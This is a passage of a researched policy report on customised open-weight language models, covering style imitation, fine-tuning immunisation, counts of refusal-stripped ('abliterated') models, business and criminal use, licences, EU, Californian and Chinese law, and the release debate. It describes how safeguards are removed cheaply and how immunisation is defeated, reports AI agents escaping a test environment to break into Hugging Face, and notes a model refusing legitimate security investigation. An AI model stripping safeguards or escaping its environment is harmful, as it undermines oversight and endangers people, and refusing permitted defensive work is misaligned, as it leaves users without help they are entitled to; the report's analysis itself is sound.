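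The model's writing also resembled the authors' to some extent before it was trained on the passages. The books are out of copyright, so some of them may have been in its pretraining data. Part of the resemblance could also come from conventions that many writers share, which removing one author's books wouldn't remove. Scharrenberg and Sun measured the result straight after unlearning and didn't test how quickly further training would restore the style. They also relied on a model's judgement, which may not match a reader's.

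Someone willing to buy the excluded books could get around the exclusion by fine-tuning the model on them, which Chakrabarty and colleagues did cheaply with GPT-4o. A model that had never been trained on those authors' work might need more fine-tuning to reach the same quality, but it would still have a general ability to adapt to a style. A list of protected names also can't cover private individuals, because the developer would need samples of their writing to make the model resist imitating them, and few people would want to hand those over for this purpose.

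Immunisation against a named person's style has had its most direct test in pictures. Li and colleagues examined image generators that other researchers had trained to resist learning the styles of five artists, including Vincent van Gogh and Kelly McKernan. They measured protection as the percentage by which immunisation reduced an adapted model's resemblance to the artist's work:

protection = 100 × (U_original − U_immunised) / U_original

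U is the resemblance after fine-tuning. A protection of 100 would mean no resemblance, and a negative value means the immunised model learned the style better than the original did.

Two methods, IMMA and CLAMP, were tested on five artists. When the attack matched the one the developers had anticipated, protection ranged from 18 to 24 for IMMA and from 18 to 40 for CLAMP, so most of the resemblance survived even under favourable conditions. Changing one ordinary training setting reduced the ranges to between 1 and 5 for IMMA and between 1 and 24 for CLAMP. Different training material also weakened the protection. Combining several such changes lowered IMMA's score for McKernan from 23.6 to −1.5. For a third method, which protects several artists at once, the change of setting lowered the average score from 20.8 to −5.3.

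Rescaling the weights without changing the model's output, as Rosati and colleagues did, also weakened the protection for all five artists. Li and colleagues tried to strengthen the defence by immunising a model against several wordings at once, but unfamiliar wordings still got past the protection. By rehearsing attacks, the developers had evidently trained the models to resist particular attacks more than the style itself. Results from image generators may not carry over fully to text, but protection also weakened in the researchers' smaller set of tests on language models.

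*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports more encouraging results for immunisation against harmful fine-tuning. Its method, BECON, withstood many long or aggressive attacks that did more damage to two earlier defences, TAR and RepNoise. Harmful behaviour still increased under some settings, and the paper concludes that current defences don't protect uniformly. Better methods could plausibly make it harder to teach a model a well-defined harmful task. But somebody would still have to define that task, which isn't possible when a novelist and an impostor want the same behaviour from the model.

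A developer could avoid having to distinguish the novelist and the company from the impostor by making the weights resist all fine-tuning. If this worked, it would stop all three and remove one of the main reasons for publishing weights. It also wouldn't prevent customisation through prompting, which by itself can already move even a closed model a long way towards a person's own style.

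## What have people done with customised open models?

Developers can't yet stop people from altering open weights, and people have made a very large number of altered versions. Alibaba claims more than 170,000 derivatives of its models, according to the gadget site Gizmochina. Hugging Face, the main download site, held over 2 million models of all kinds in September 2025. Models advertised as lacking safeguards are a small part of that total, but researchers have counted them more carefully than the rest.

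### Counting models without safeguards

The counts differ mainly because they cover different things. In the table, a repository is a folder on Hugging Face that usually holds one model. "Abliterated" is a common label for a model whose weights someone has edited to suppress refusals. The sources are *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) and a talk by Casper.

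| Source | Counted up to | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching any of 18 search terms | 8,608 |
| Casper | November 2025 | Models found by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated" | about 7,000 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories connected with removing safeguards, published since January 2024 | 12,360 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | over 6,000 |

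Casper's total is lower than Sokhansanj's from two months earlier, probably because he used only two search terms. Sokhansanj's terms included "roleplay", which could bring in models trained to play characters rather than to ignore safety rules. Only 3,471 of the repositories in the 10a Labs total contain original altered models. Another 8,164 are compressed copies, 547 are merges with other models and 178 are training datasets. GPT-5 sorted the repositories in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

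Counts made with the same method over time show rapid growth. Michigan Public compares its figure of over 6,000 with about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original altered models a month until a free tool automated the work in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Most altered models are small enough to run on a home computer, but people can alter large ones too. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a leading model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

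The label "uncensored" is usually but not always accurate. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied at least partly with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. All the repositories in that study had a total of 43.1 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Altered models therefore have a substantial following but don't dominate the use of open weights.

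### Company products

Some of the best evidence about ordinary business use comes from a congressional investigation meant to discourage American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report that examined the rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff, so their use of open-weight models is confirmed.

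Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Airbnb was drawn to Qwen partly because it could customise the model. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) reports that Airbnb contrasted the "full flexibility" of open weights with the "limited flexibility" of proprietary models. The daily figures don't measure whether guests get better answers or whether the summaries are accurate.

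IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with computing and running costs of at least $5,000. The company estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. This suggests that most of its uses don't depend on extensive customisation. DoorDash also treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and uses several overlapping guardrails.

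Anysphere changed its model the most. It built Composer 2, its main programming model, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and sold the result under its own name. The public learned about the use of Kimi only after an independent developer identified it. Anysphere has since told the committees that it may phase out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

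Specialist companies have also trained open models for their own fields. Yicai Global's opinion piece *China's Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises* gives two legal examples. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, trained its first in-house model from Kimi K3, and Thomson Reuters built one on Qwen at a reported cost of $40 million, far more than it costs to fine-tune a model on an author's books.

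These companies may choose open models for their price, so it is hard to say how much customisation matters to them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Chinese open-weight models, which requires no retraining. Anysphere clearly needed weights that it could train further, but a cheap closed model might have worked just as well for many other companies.

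### Fiction, research and political censorship

Some writers have ordinary creative reasons for wanting models that refuse less often. A blogger at The Servitor complains that mainstream models won't write violent material, which action scenes often need, and also mentions role-playing games, virtual companions and erotica. This is one person's account, but 10a Labs also found 92 applications for sexual role-play or storytelling that use models without safeguards. They had few followers on average, so most look like small personal projects. These figures don't cover how readers or players respond to the results.

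Researchers also depend on open weights. The experiments on training lasting characters into models, predicting people's choices in psychology studies and filtering biology out of pretraining all required access that closed models don't normally provide. Casper, who spends much of his time warning about open-weight models, also thinks it is hard to overstate how much they help safety research. The main benefit of this work is knowledge that other people can check, so the number of users is a poor measure of a research model's value.

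Removing refusals can also make a model more informative. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, an altered version of DeepSeek-R1. The original often avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, or repeated the official position on them. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 such subjects, gathered some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model to answer factually. In the company's own tests, R1 1776 no longer avoided these subjects and was about as good as the original at maths and reasoning.

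Perplexity published the new weights, which confirms that it started from an open model and customised it. The company tested the model's answers, but not whether people who read them became better informed. The change was also less stable than it first appeared, as Can Rager and colleagues later found that a compressed copy of a smaller version again gave refusals in line with the Chinese government's position.

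### Propaganda

The clearest reported use of altered open weights for propaganda is CopyCop, a Russian network of websites that pose as news outlets. The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that the network had created at least 200 new sites since March. It concluded that CopyCop was writing articles on its own servers using versions of Meta's Llama 3 with their safeguards removed. Recorded Future's analysts inferred the use of open weights from outside the network, though the inference is well supported.

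Customisation probably helped CopyCop in two ways. A model without refusals will rewrite news with whatever slant the operator wants, and a model on the operator's own server has no provider that can close the account. But large-scale propaganda doesn't require either. DCWeekly, an earlier site linked to the same network, used OpenAI's closed GPT-3. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) found that DCWeekly published much more after it adopted the model, and that in a survey experiment its articles were about as persuasive as before. The experiment measured the articles' effect on recruited readers, and because DCWeekly used a closed model, the study doesn't show how much CopyCop gained from switching to open weights.

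### Crime and extremism

Criminals have used open-weight models since at least 2023 or early 2024. In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) investigated services that sell or share language models for malicious purposes and identified the models behind some of them. Two used Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model whose lack of filtering was part of its appeal. Among the unrestricted models the researchers compared, however, two closed ones from OpenAI were better than two open ones at writing malicious code and creating phishing emails and websites. Open models have improved greatly since then, so this ranking is mainly of historical interest. The comparison also measured the quality of the output, not how many people it deceived.

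More recently, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built around models without safeguards on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, including software for hacking, fraud and content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. The remaining 75% could serve good or bad purposes. General chatbots are the largest group, at 37%, while cybersecurity and document-processing tools make up 16% each. The applications had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or an average of seven each. Some may never have harmed anyone, and a few could have been used heavily by people who didn't star them.

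In two of the malicious applications that 10a Labs examined closely, most of the customisation happened outside the weights. Their maker took an existing model that already lacked safeguards and added instructions, tools and an interface. The person who removes a model's refusals may therefore not know the person who uses it for harm. Only 24% of the people who published models they had altered themselves also repackaged models for home computers.

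In autumn 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a matter of days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes weights but also offers its models online, so it is unclear from that description whether the attacker ran the model privately or altered it. The breaches did real harm, but it is uncertain how much of it to attribute to open weights.

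The evidence on extremists has a similar gap. By July 2026, researchers who track terrorist use of AI had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which an AI system gave operational help. These involved at least 11 tools, but the totals don't separate open-weight models from closed chatbots. In a test, two publicly available models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. This shows that such models would help an extremist who asked, but not that any of them has done so.

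Open weights have a better-documented role in child sexual abuse imagery. Casper cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, that offenders prefer open models because they run offline with little chance of moderation. These models generate images, so the finding doesn't necessarily apply to language models.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a fraudster fine-tuning an open-weight language model on one person's messages to deceive that person's family or colleagues, which is the crime closest to the research on style. The crime may still be rare, perhaps because a stock message from a hacked account works well enough without a close imitation. But investigators would also find it hard to recognise, because the victim has only a few short messages to show them.

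### Why private use leaves so little trace

WYSU (2026) reports that it is difficult to get a full picture of how people use open models, because they can run them unobserved on their own computers. Researchers have to rely on the traces some users leave in public.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, provides one such trace. In August 2026, open-weight models received 60% of its American traffic, measured in tokens. The House report warns that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese open models, because they omit companies that run the models on their own machines. The data reveal even less about models without safeguards, since only one of the service's 529 models was of that kind when Sokhansanj checked in October 2025.

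*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 public-facing services that run self-hosted language models. That total excludes models on laptops or inside companies' private networks, and some of the services may run unaltered models. Private use is rarely visible from outside, but Chinese military procurement records show some of it. According to IANS, one project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

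Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts another download each time someone downloads the same model to a new machine, so a company whose system starts a new cloud server every hour could account for 8,760 downloads a year. But one download can also serve many people. Airbnb's assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day, or about 29 million a year, and in principle the company would need to download the original weights only once.

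The number of published models has the same weakness. Thousands of altered models could go unused, while one causes most of the harm or does most of the good. Many are never published. Someone who trains a model on a relative's letters has no reason to upload the result, whether the purpose is a family memoir or a fraud. Someone who customises a model with a system prompt doesn't create a new model to count. The totals therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on harm or benefit.

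The known cases aren't a representative sample. Airbnb's figures became public because Congress asked for them, CopyCop's because it published its articles openly, and the origin of Composer 2 because an outsider happened to look. Fraudsters try to stay hidden, and a novelist who uses a private model to revise her drafts has little reason to tell anyone. Nobody knows which group is larger.

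## What do licences and laws require?

A regulator can see very little when someone trains a model at home on a neighbour's letters. Most rules that affect customised models apply to more visible acts, such as releasing weights, hosting them for download, running a chatbot for customers or publishing machine-written text. The main exception is the licence, which in principle also covers what its holder does in private.

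### What a licence forbids

A licence sets the conditions for using a model's weights. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 were written for ordinary software and have few conditions. Anyone who passes on a copy has to include the licence text and the copyright notice, and under Apache 2.0 they also have to mark the files they changed. Neither licence has terms on impersonation or undisclosed use of AI. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, so Perplexity was free to retrain it and publish the result as R1 1776. Training R1 on stolen letters to impersonate their writer wouldn't break the licence either.

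Other developers add a use policy, as Amazon did with Ergo. The table compares the permissive licences with Meta's 2025 licence and use policy for Llama 4.

| | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating someone without consent or legal right | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Presenting output as human-written | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Fraud and disinformation | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
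| Publishing an altered copy | Allowed, with the original notices | Allowed, under the same licence and with "Llama" at the start of the name |

Meta's policy bans impersonating someone without their consent, a restriction that nobody has managed to build into the weights. A novelist who trains Llama on her own letters complies, but someone who uses the same letters to pose as her without permission doesn't. The policy's ban on presenting output as human-written is harder to apply. If someone has Llama draft an email in their style and sends it under their own name, they haven't claimed that a person wrote it, but the recipient will assume so. A strict reading of the ban would forbid a lot of everyday ghostwriting, while a loose one would forbid only outright lies about who wrote the text.

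Breaking the policy has had few visible consequences. Özcan and colleagues think developers often have limited means of enforcing such terms, and mention reports that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. CopyCop's use of Llama 3 for disinformation would be another breach. Meta can terminate the licence of users who break its terms, and they must then delete the model, but Meta has no technical means of forcing them to. No court case over impersonation with an open-weight language model seems to be publicly known.

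The legal basis for licensing weights is also unsettled. Copyright traditionally protects what people create, whereas a training program computes the weights. If copyright doesn't cover them, the developer has to rely on contract, which normally binds only those who agreed to it and so may not bind someone who copied the file from a friend.

### What the developer must do

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements but must still meet the other two.

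This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The provider of such a model has to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The exemption also requires a sufficiently open licence, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences with restrictions that depend on the number of users. Llama 4's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, so it doesn't qualify.

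A separate code of practice for general-purpose models, also from July 2025, is voluntary. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users, because misuse of open weights is hard to monitor after release. These measures can affect the version a private customiser starts from, but they don't restrict what that person does with it.

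Article 50 of the Act deals more directly with machine-written text. Providers of generative systems must mark their output in a machine-readable form, and the exemption for open-source models doesn't remove this duty. It has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transitional period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Signing the code of practice for this article is voluntary, but the duty binds companies whether or not they sign, as PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) points out. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that the code will still become an important reference point for showing compliance.

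The Commission's summary of the code covers text, images, audio and video, but contains no separate rule for open weights. It refers to marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, "as far as technically feasible". That qualification matters a lot for open weights, because anyone who has the weights can leave out a marking program, and ordinary fine-tuning tends to wear away a mark in the weights themselves. A regulator could accept a fragile mark as the best available or decide that it isn't robust enough.

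There is also some doubt about who has to add the mark. Article 50 applies to AI systems, and a set of weights is arguably only a model until somebody adds an interface. A developer that runs its own chat service clearly provides a system, but one that only publishes weights could argue that the duty falls on whoever builds a product from them. PPC Land reports that the Commission issued guidelines on 20 July 2026 on who falls within the article's scope.

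California's AI Transparency Act also requires developers to mark images, video and audio. Its definition of generative AI includes text systems, but these duties don't cover text, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains, so the provider of a text-only model has nothing to mark. An image generator's provider must add a "latent disclosure", a hidden record of who made the system, which version produced the image, and when. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the Act, suggests a possible reason for leaving out text. It notes that work on standards for watermarking images and video has progressed, but that it is "far less clear" how to watermark text.

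According to the same analysis, Disability Rights California argued that an AI voice tool replaces natural speech for someone with ALS or cerebral palsy, so a label would misrepresent the speaker's own words as synthetic and might reveal a disability. It proposed exempting such audio tools, but the bill's author worried that bad actors would exploit an outright exemption. The law as signed exempts systems designed primarily as assistive technology until 1 January 2029, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). Because the exemption depends on what a system is designed for, it suits a dedicated speech device better than a general language model, which the same person might use both for speaking and for other tasks.

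Özcan and colleagues report that China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but focus mainly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels on text from services that write or converse as a person would, and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. Because these rules govern services offered to the public, a company that runs an altered Qwen model for customers in China has to label its output, but the rules don't cover someone who runs the same model only for personal use.

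### When does altering a model create new duties?

Someone who fine-tunes a model could in theory become responsible for it as a provider under the EU Act. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission tied this to the amount of computation. A modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if

computation for the modification > 1/3 × computation for training the original model

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, they compare the compute used for the modification with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

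A common estimate for training a language model is 6 FLOP per weight per token. Take a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures for Llama 3.1 8B. Training it took about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose someone has 500 letters of 400 tokens each and uses LoRA to train the model on them three times over. That makes 600,000 tokens, and

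6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁵) = 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

The true figure would be somewhat lower, because LoRA doesn't calculate updates for the original weights. The table compares this job with one as long as the longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight model | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 letters, three times over | 600,000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ | 0.000012% |
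| As long as the attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 300 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.006% |
| Enough to reach the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100% |

The letter-writer would need over 4 billion letters to become a provider. The job would still be more than a million times too small if the fixed amount of 10²³ FLOP were used instead.

The test measures computation, which is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. The journalists who stripped the guardrails from Llama 3.3 needed less than ten minutes, so their computation would also have been far below the threshold. But if the threshold were so low that every small fine-tuning job created a new provider, students and hobbyists would have to produce documentation and copyright policies for models they had barely altered, and regulators would learn little from most of it.

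A modifier who falls below the threshold can still be subject to Article 50, because anyone who builds a chatbot from an altered model and offers it under their own name provides an AI system, however little training they did. The Act's definition of a provider also includes putting a system into service for one's own use, so a regulator could arguably treat a private customiser as one. But a regulator seems unlikely to find such a person or think the effort worthwhile.

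California tries to control modification through the licence. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, as it stood in September 2026, requires a provider that licenses its system to include a contract term obliging the licensee to keep the marking function. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled this function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. If the licensee keeps using it, the authorities can ask a court to order the licensee to stop.

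These rules suit a company with a list of business customers, which an open-weight developer usually doesn't have. The developer may also have given up the power to revoke its licence. The copyright licence in Apache 2.0 is expressly irrevocable. A user who breaks its terms may lose it, but those terms don't require anyone to keep a marking function. A developer that wanted to comply would presumably have to choose a different licence before release.

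SB 1000, the amending bill, became law on 30 September 2026. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in June required providers to act within 72 hours, but only against "identifiable" licensees. It also stated that providers don't have to monitor or investigate what licensees do with a system. The industry group TechNet still objected that the bill made developers police their customers, and wanted licensees to have direct duties. The objection is weaker for open weights, because a developer that doesn't know who has its model and has no duty to find out will rarely have to act.

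SB 1000 may create a more direct duty for some people who modify models. The Act previously covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. An individual who alters an image generator and puts it online could fit that description. They wouldn't have to mark anything if they altered a text-only model, or if they kept the altered copy on their own computer, where it isn't publicly accessible.

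### What hosts and platforms must do

A host such as Hugging Face can see the altered models that people upload to it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) relies on this by regulating hosts. From 1 January 2027, a website or app that offers Californians a generative system's code or weights for download must not "knowingly make available" a system that does not place the required disclosures. The duty covers both free and paid downloads, and the bill sets no minimum size for the host.

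The bill probably has little effect on language models, because the disclosures it covers are for images, video and audio. The more sensible reading is that a host must remove a system only if the law required that system to place disclosures in the first place. A very literal reading would ban every text-only model, since none of them places such disclosures. Even for image generators, the word "knowingly" limits the host's duty. Hugging Face holds millions of models, and the bill doesn't expressly require a host to test them all. A detailed complaint about a particular model might be enough to give the host the required knowledge.

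The bill sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation. For providers, large online platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a new violation, so 30 days would cost $150,000. The bill does not list hosting platforms there, so a host that kept one offending model online for 30 days might owe only $5,000, although a court could count the violations differently.

The host's duty can affect someone who publishes an altered model, but it can't affect copies that people have already downloaded, or someone who trains a model on a relative's letters and doesn't publish it.

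Platforms where people post content have different duties. From January 2027, AB 853 requires social networks, search engines and similar services with more than 2 million monthly users to look for provenance data (embedded information about a file's origin), show users what they find, and avoid knowingly removing it where technically feasible. AB 2713, another 2026 law, revised these requirements, according to Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) and Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). These rules help only if the content carries provenance data. When someone pastes a paragraph from a local model into a post, the platform normally receives only the words.

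China's labelling rules go further. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels, and if they find none, they can still label the content as suspected AI output based on other traces of generation. This could catch unmarked text from a private model, but only if the platform has a detector that recognises it, and fine-tuning can make detectors no more accurate than chance.

### What publishers and chatbot operators must do

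Rules on publishing can apply to a private copy of a model because they don't depend on how somebody obtained or altered it. Article 50 of the EU AI Act places the duty to label text on people who use generative AI for professional purposes, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes first draft of Code of Practice* (2025). The duty covers text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, a notice about the final code, adds that the duty applies when the text has had no human review or editorial control.

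A news site that automatically publishes articles from a fine-tuned Llama therefore has to label them, even if the model has never left the site's server. No label is necessary if an editor reviews each article and the site takes responsibility for it. This exception makes sense if the aim is to make somebody accountable for what the public reads. It does much less to tell readers who wrote the text, and outsiders will find it hard to check whether an editor read an article before publication.

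These rules barely cover imitation of a particular person. The Act separately requires deepfakes to be labelled, but it defines them as images, audio or video, so a forged letter in someone's style isn't one. California has a similar gap. According to Wiley, SB 1111, which the Legislature passed in 2026, clarifies that a person's voice or likeness includes certain computer-generated replicas, but neither term obviously covers a way of writing.

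China's labelling rules apply to ordinary users as well as professionals. People who post generated content on a platform have to declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge the labels. Someone who posts text from a private model must therefore declare it, even if no company had to label it. But unless the platform can detect the text itself, it relies on users to declare it.

For chatbots, the important duty is to disclose that they are AI. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In 2026 China added rules for services that simulate a human personality, and a December 2025 draft required providers to tell users clearly that they were talking to an AI.

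California's AB 1609 makes the business that uses a chatbot responsible for not passing it off as human. From 1 January 2027, private companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that serve Californian customers may not present a customer-service chatbot as human, National Law Review reports. They must also disclose that it is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. Airbnb's revenue is far above that threshold, so its assistant built on Qwen would presumably have to comply. Airbnb would be responsible whether the chatbot's human identity came from Airbnb itself, Alibaba or a careless system prompt. This particular law would not cover a small clinic with an AI "neurosurgeon".

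Small private frauds also fall outside most of these rules. If an impostor trains a model on a woman's messages and uses it to ask her brother for money, the text isn't addressed to the public and the impostor isn't a large business. The model's licence may forbid this, but the developer is unlikely to find out. It is still fraud, as it would be if the impostor had written the messages himself. A prosecutor has to prove that he sent them and meant to deceive, but doesn't need to know which model wrote them or whether anyone had altered it.

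## Should developers go on releasing such models?

Most rules on customised models take effect only when somebody publishes a text, hosts an altered copy or runs a chatbot. A developer can act earlier and more simply by keeping the weights private, and governments could require this for some models. Few people in the debate want to end open releases altogether. Most of the disagreement is about which models are safe enough to publish and who should decide.

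### The case for release

In July 2026 a large group of companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face, argued for release in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They say that open weights free customers from dependence on one supplier, give them control of their own data, and let more people study and improve AI. They also expect competition to lower prices and spread the benefits.

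An incident from the previous month supports the first of these arguments. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. A company running downloaded weights would have been able to keep using its model. *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, in the Hindustan Times, applies the same argument to countries, since one government can switch off the AI that another country relies on.

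The best reply is that open weights secure access only to the models a holder already has. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A country that relies on open weights can therefore lose access to future versions. But its current models would keep working while it looked for another supplier, an assurance Anthropic's customers did not have in June.

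Privacy matters most to users such as hospitals and governments, which can run an open-weight model without sending records to anyone else. A closed provider can promise not to keep a customer's data, and that will be enough for many companies, though they have to trust the promise. A model run locally also doesn't have to wait for a distant server, and it keeps working when the connection fails. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which needs both.

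Instead of publishing a model's weights, a developer could keep the model closed and give selected outside researchers access to them. This could support some safety work, but the developer would then choose who studies its product. Students and small laboratories would probably be the first to miss out.

One argument for releasing open models is that any company with servers can offer them to customers, so hosts have to compete on price. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* expects this to push prices towards the cost of computing. Sceptics can point to the signatories' own interests. The Hindustan Times observes that Meta's free models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business, and that Nvidia benefits when many small companies need chips. The House committee adds that Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support, so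 today's prices may not last. These points make the savings less certain, but they don't show that the competition harms customers.

Supporters also value freedom from defaults that someone else chose. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August, calls open weights the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, because otherwise the user has to accept a company's changing restrictions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about a government favouring one kind of model than about the security risks of open ones. Perplexity's R1 1776, the DeepSeek model altered to stop avoiding subjects censored in China, shows that people who hold the weights can reject a state's defaults as well as a company's.

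Defaults can also hinder security work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings reports that Claude refused much of the work when Hugging Face tried to use it to investigate, because its guardrails "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". Hugging Face then used Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The incident is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse them, but weaker evidence that everybody needs one, because a closed provider could offer vetted defenders a less restricted version. Hugging Face, however, had no time to apply for an exemption.

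### The case for limits

The letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. The two sides disagree about how much this matters.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, emphasise that a release cannot be undone. They accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights, but don't regard this as evidence of safety, because the models are improving quickly and the first clear evidence of danger could be a disaster.

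In reply, Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best closed models stay about six months ahead of the best open ones, so society would usually see a dangerous ability in a closed model first and have time to prepare. It also argues that campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill and probably fail, because governments resist burdensome precautions but react strongly after a first, limited disaster. It expects that a serious wave of AI-assisted hacking would soon lead to a ban. The blog does not extend this argument to a superintelligent AI that tries to take power, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

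The main weakness of waiting for a disaster before banning new releases is that the ban would not withdraw the model that caused it. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that AI might also advance so fast that no small biological attack comes before a large one. The warning period may be short. The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. Many organisations could not replace their old software in that time.

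Critics also object that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Supporters reply that closed models can lose their safeguards too, and that strict safeguards cause problems of their own, as Hugging Face discovered. The first reply is only partly convincing, because the provider of a closed model can still shut down the altered version if it notices the problem.

Some opponents of mandatory safety tests use the same objection to argue that testing the original model is pointless, because criminals will strip out the safeguards anyway. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that the possibility of removing a safety feature is no reason to leave it out. That is true, and many users will never try to remove it. But because safeguards can be removed, a better test would have evaluators remove them first and then measure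 what the model can do.

The third concern is that nobody can monitor private use. Özcan and colleagues argue that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if no one can monitor and respond to misuse. But no release can give the hospital privacy without also letting the fraudster go unobserved. Supporters can fairly add that fraud leaves traces elsewhere, such as messages and bank transfers. Monitoring by a developer isn't always enough either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running under OpenAI's control.

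### How much does one more release add?

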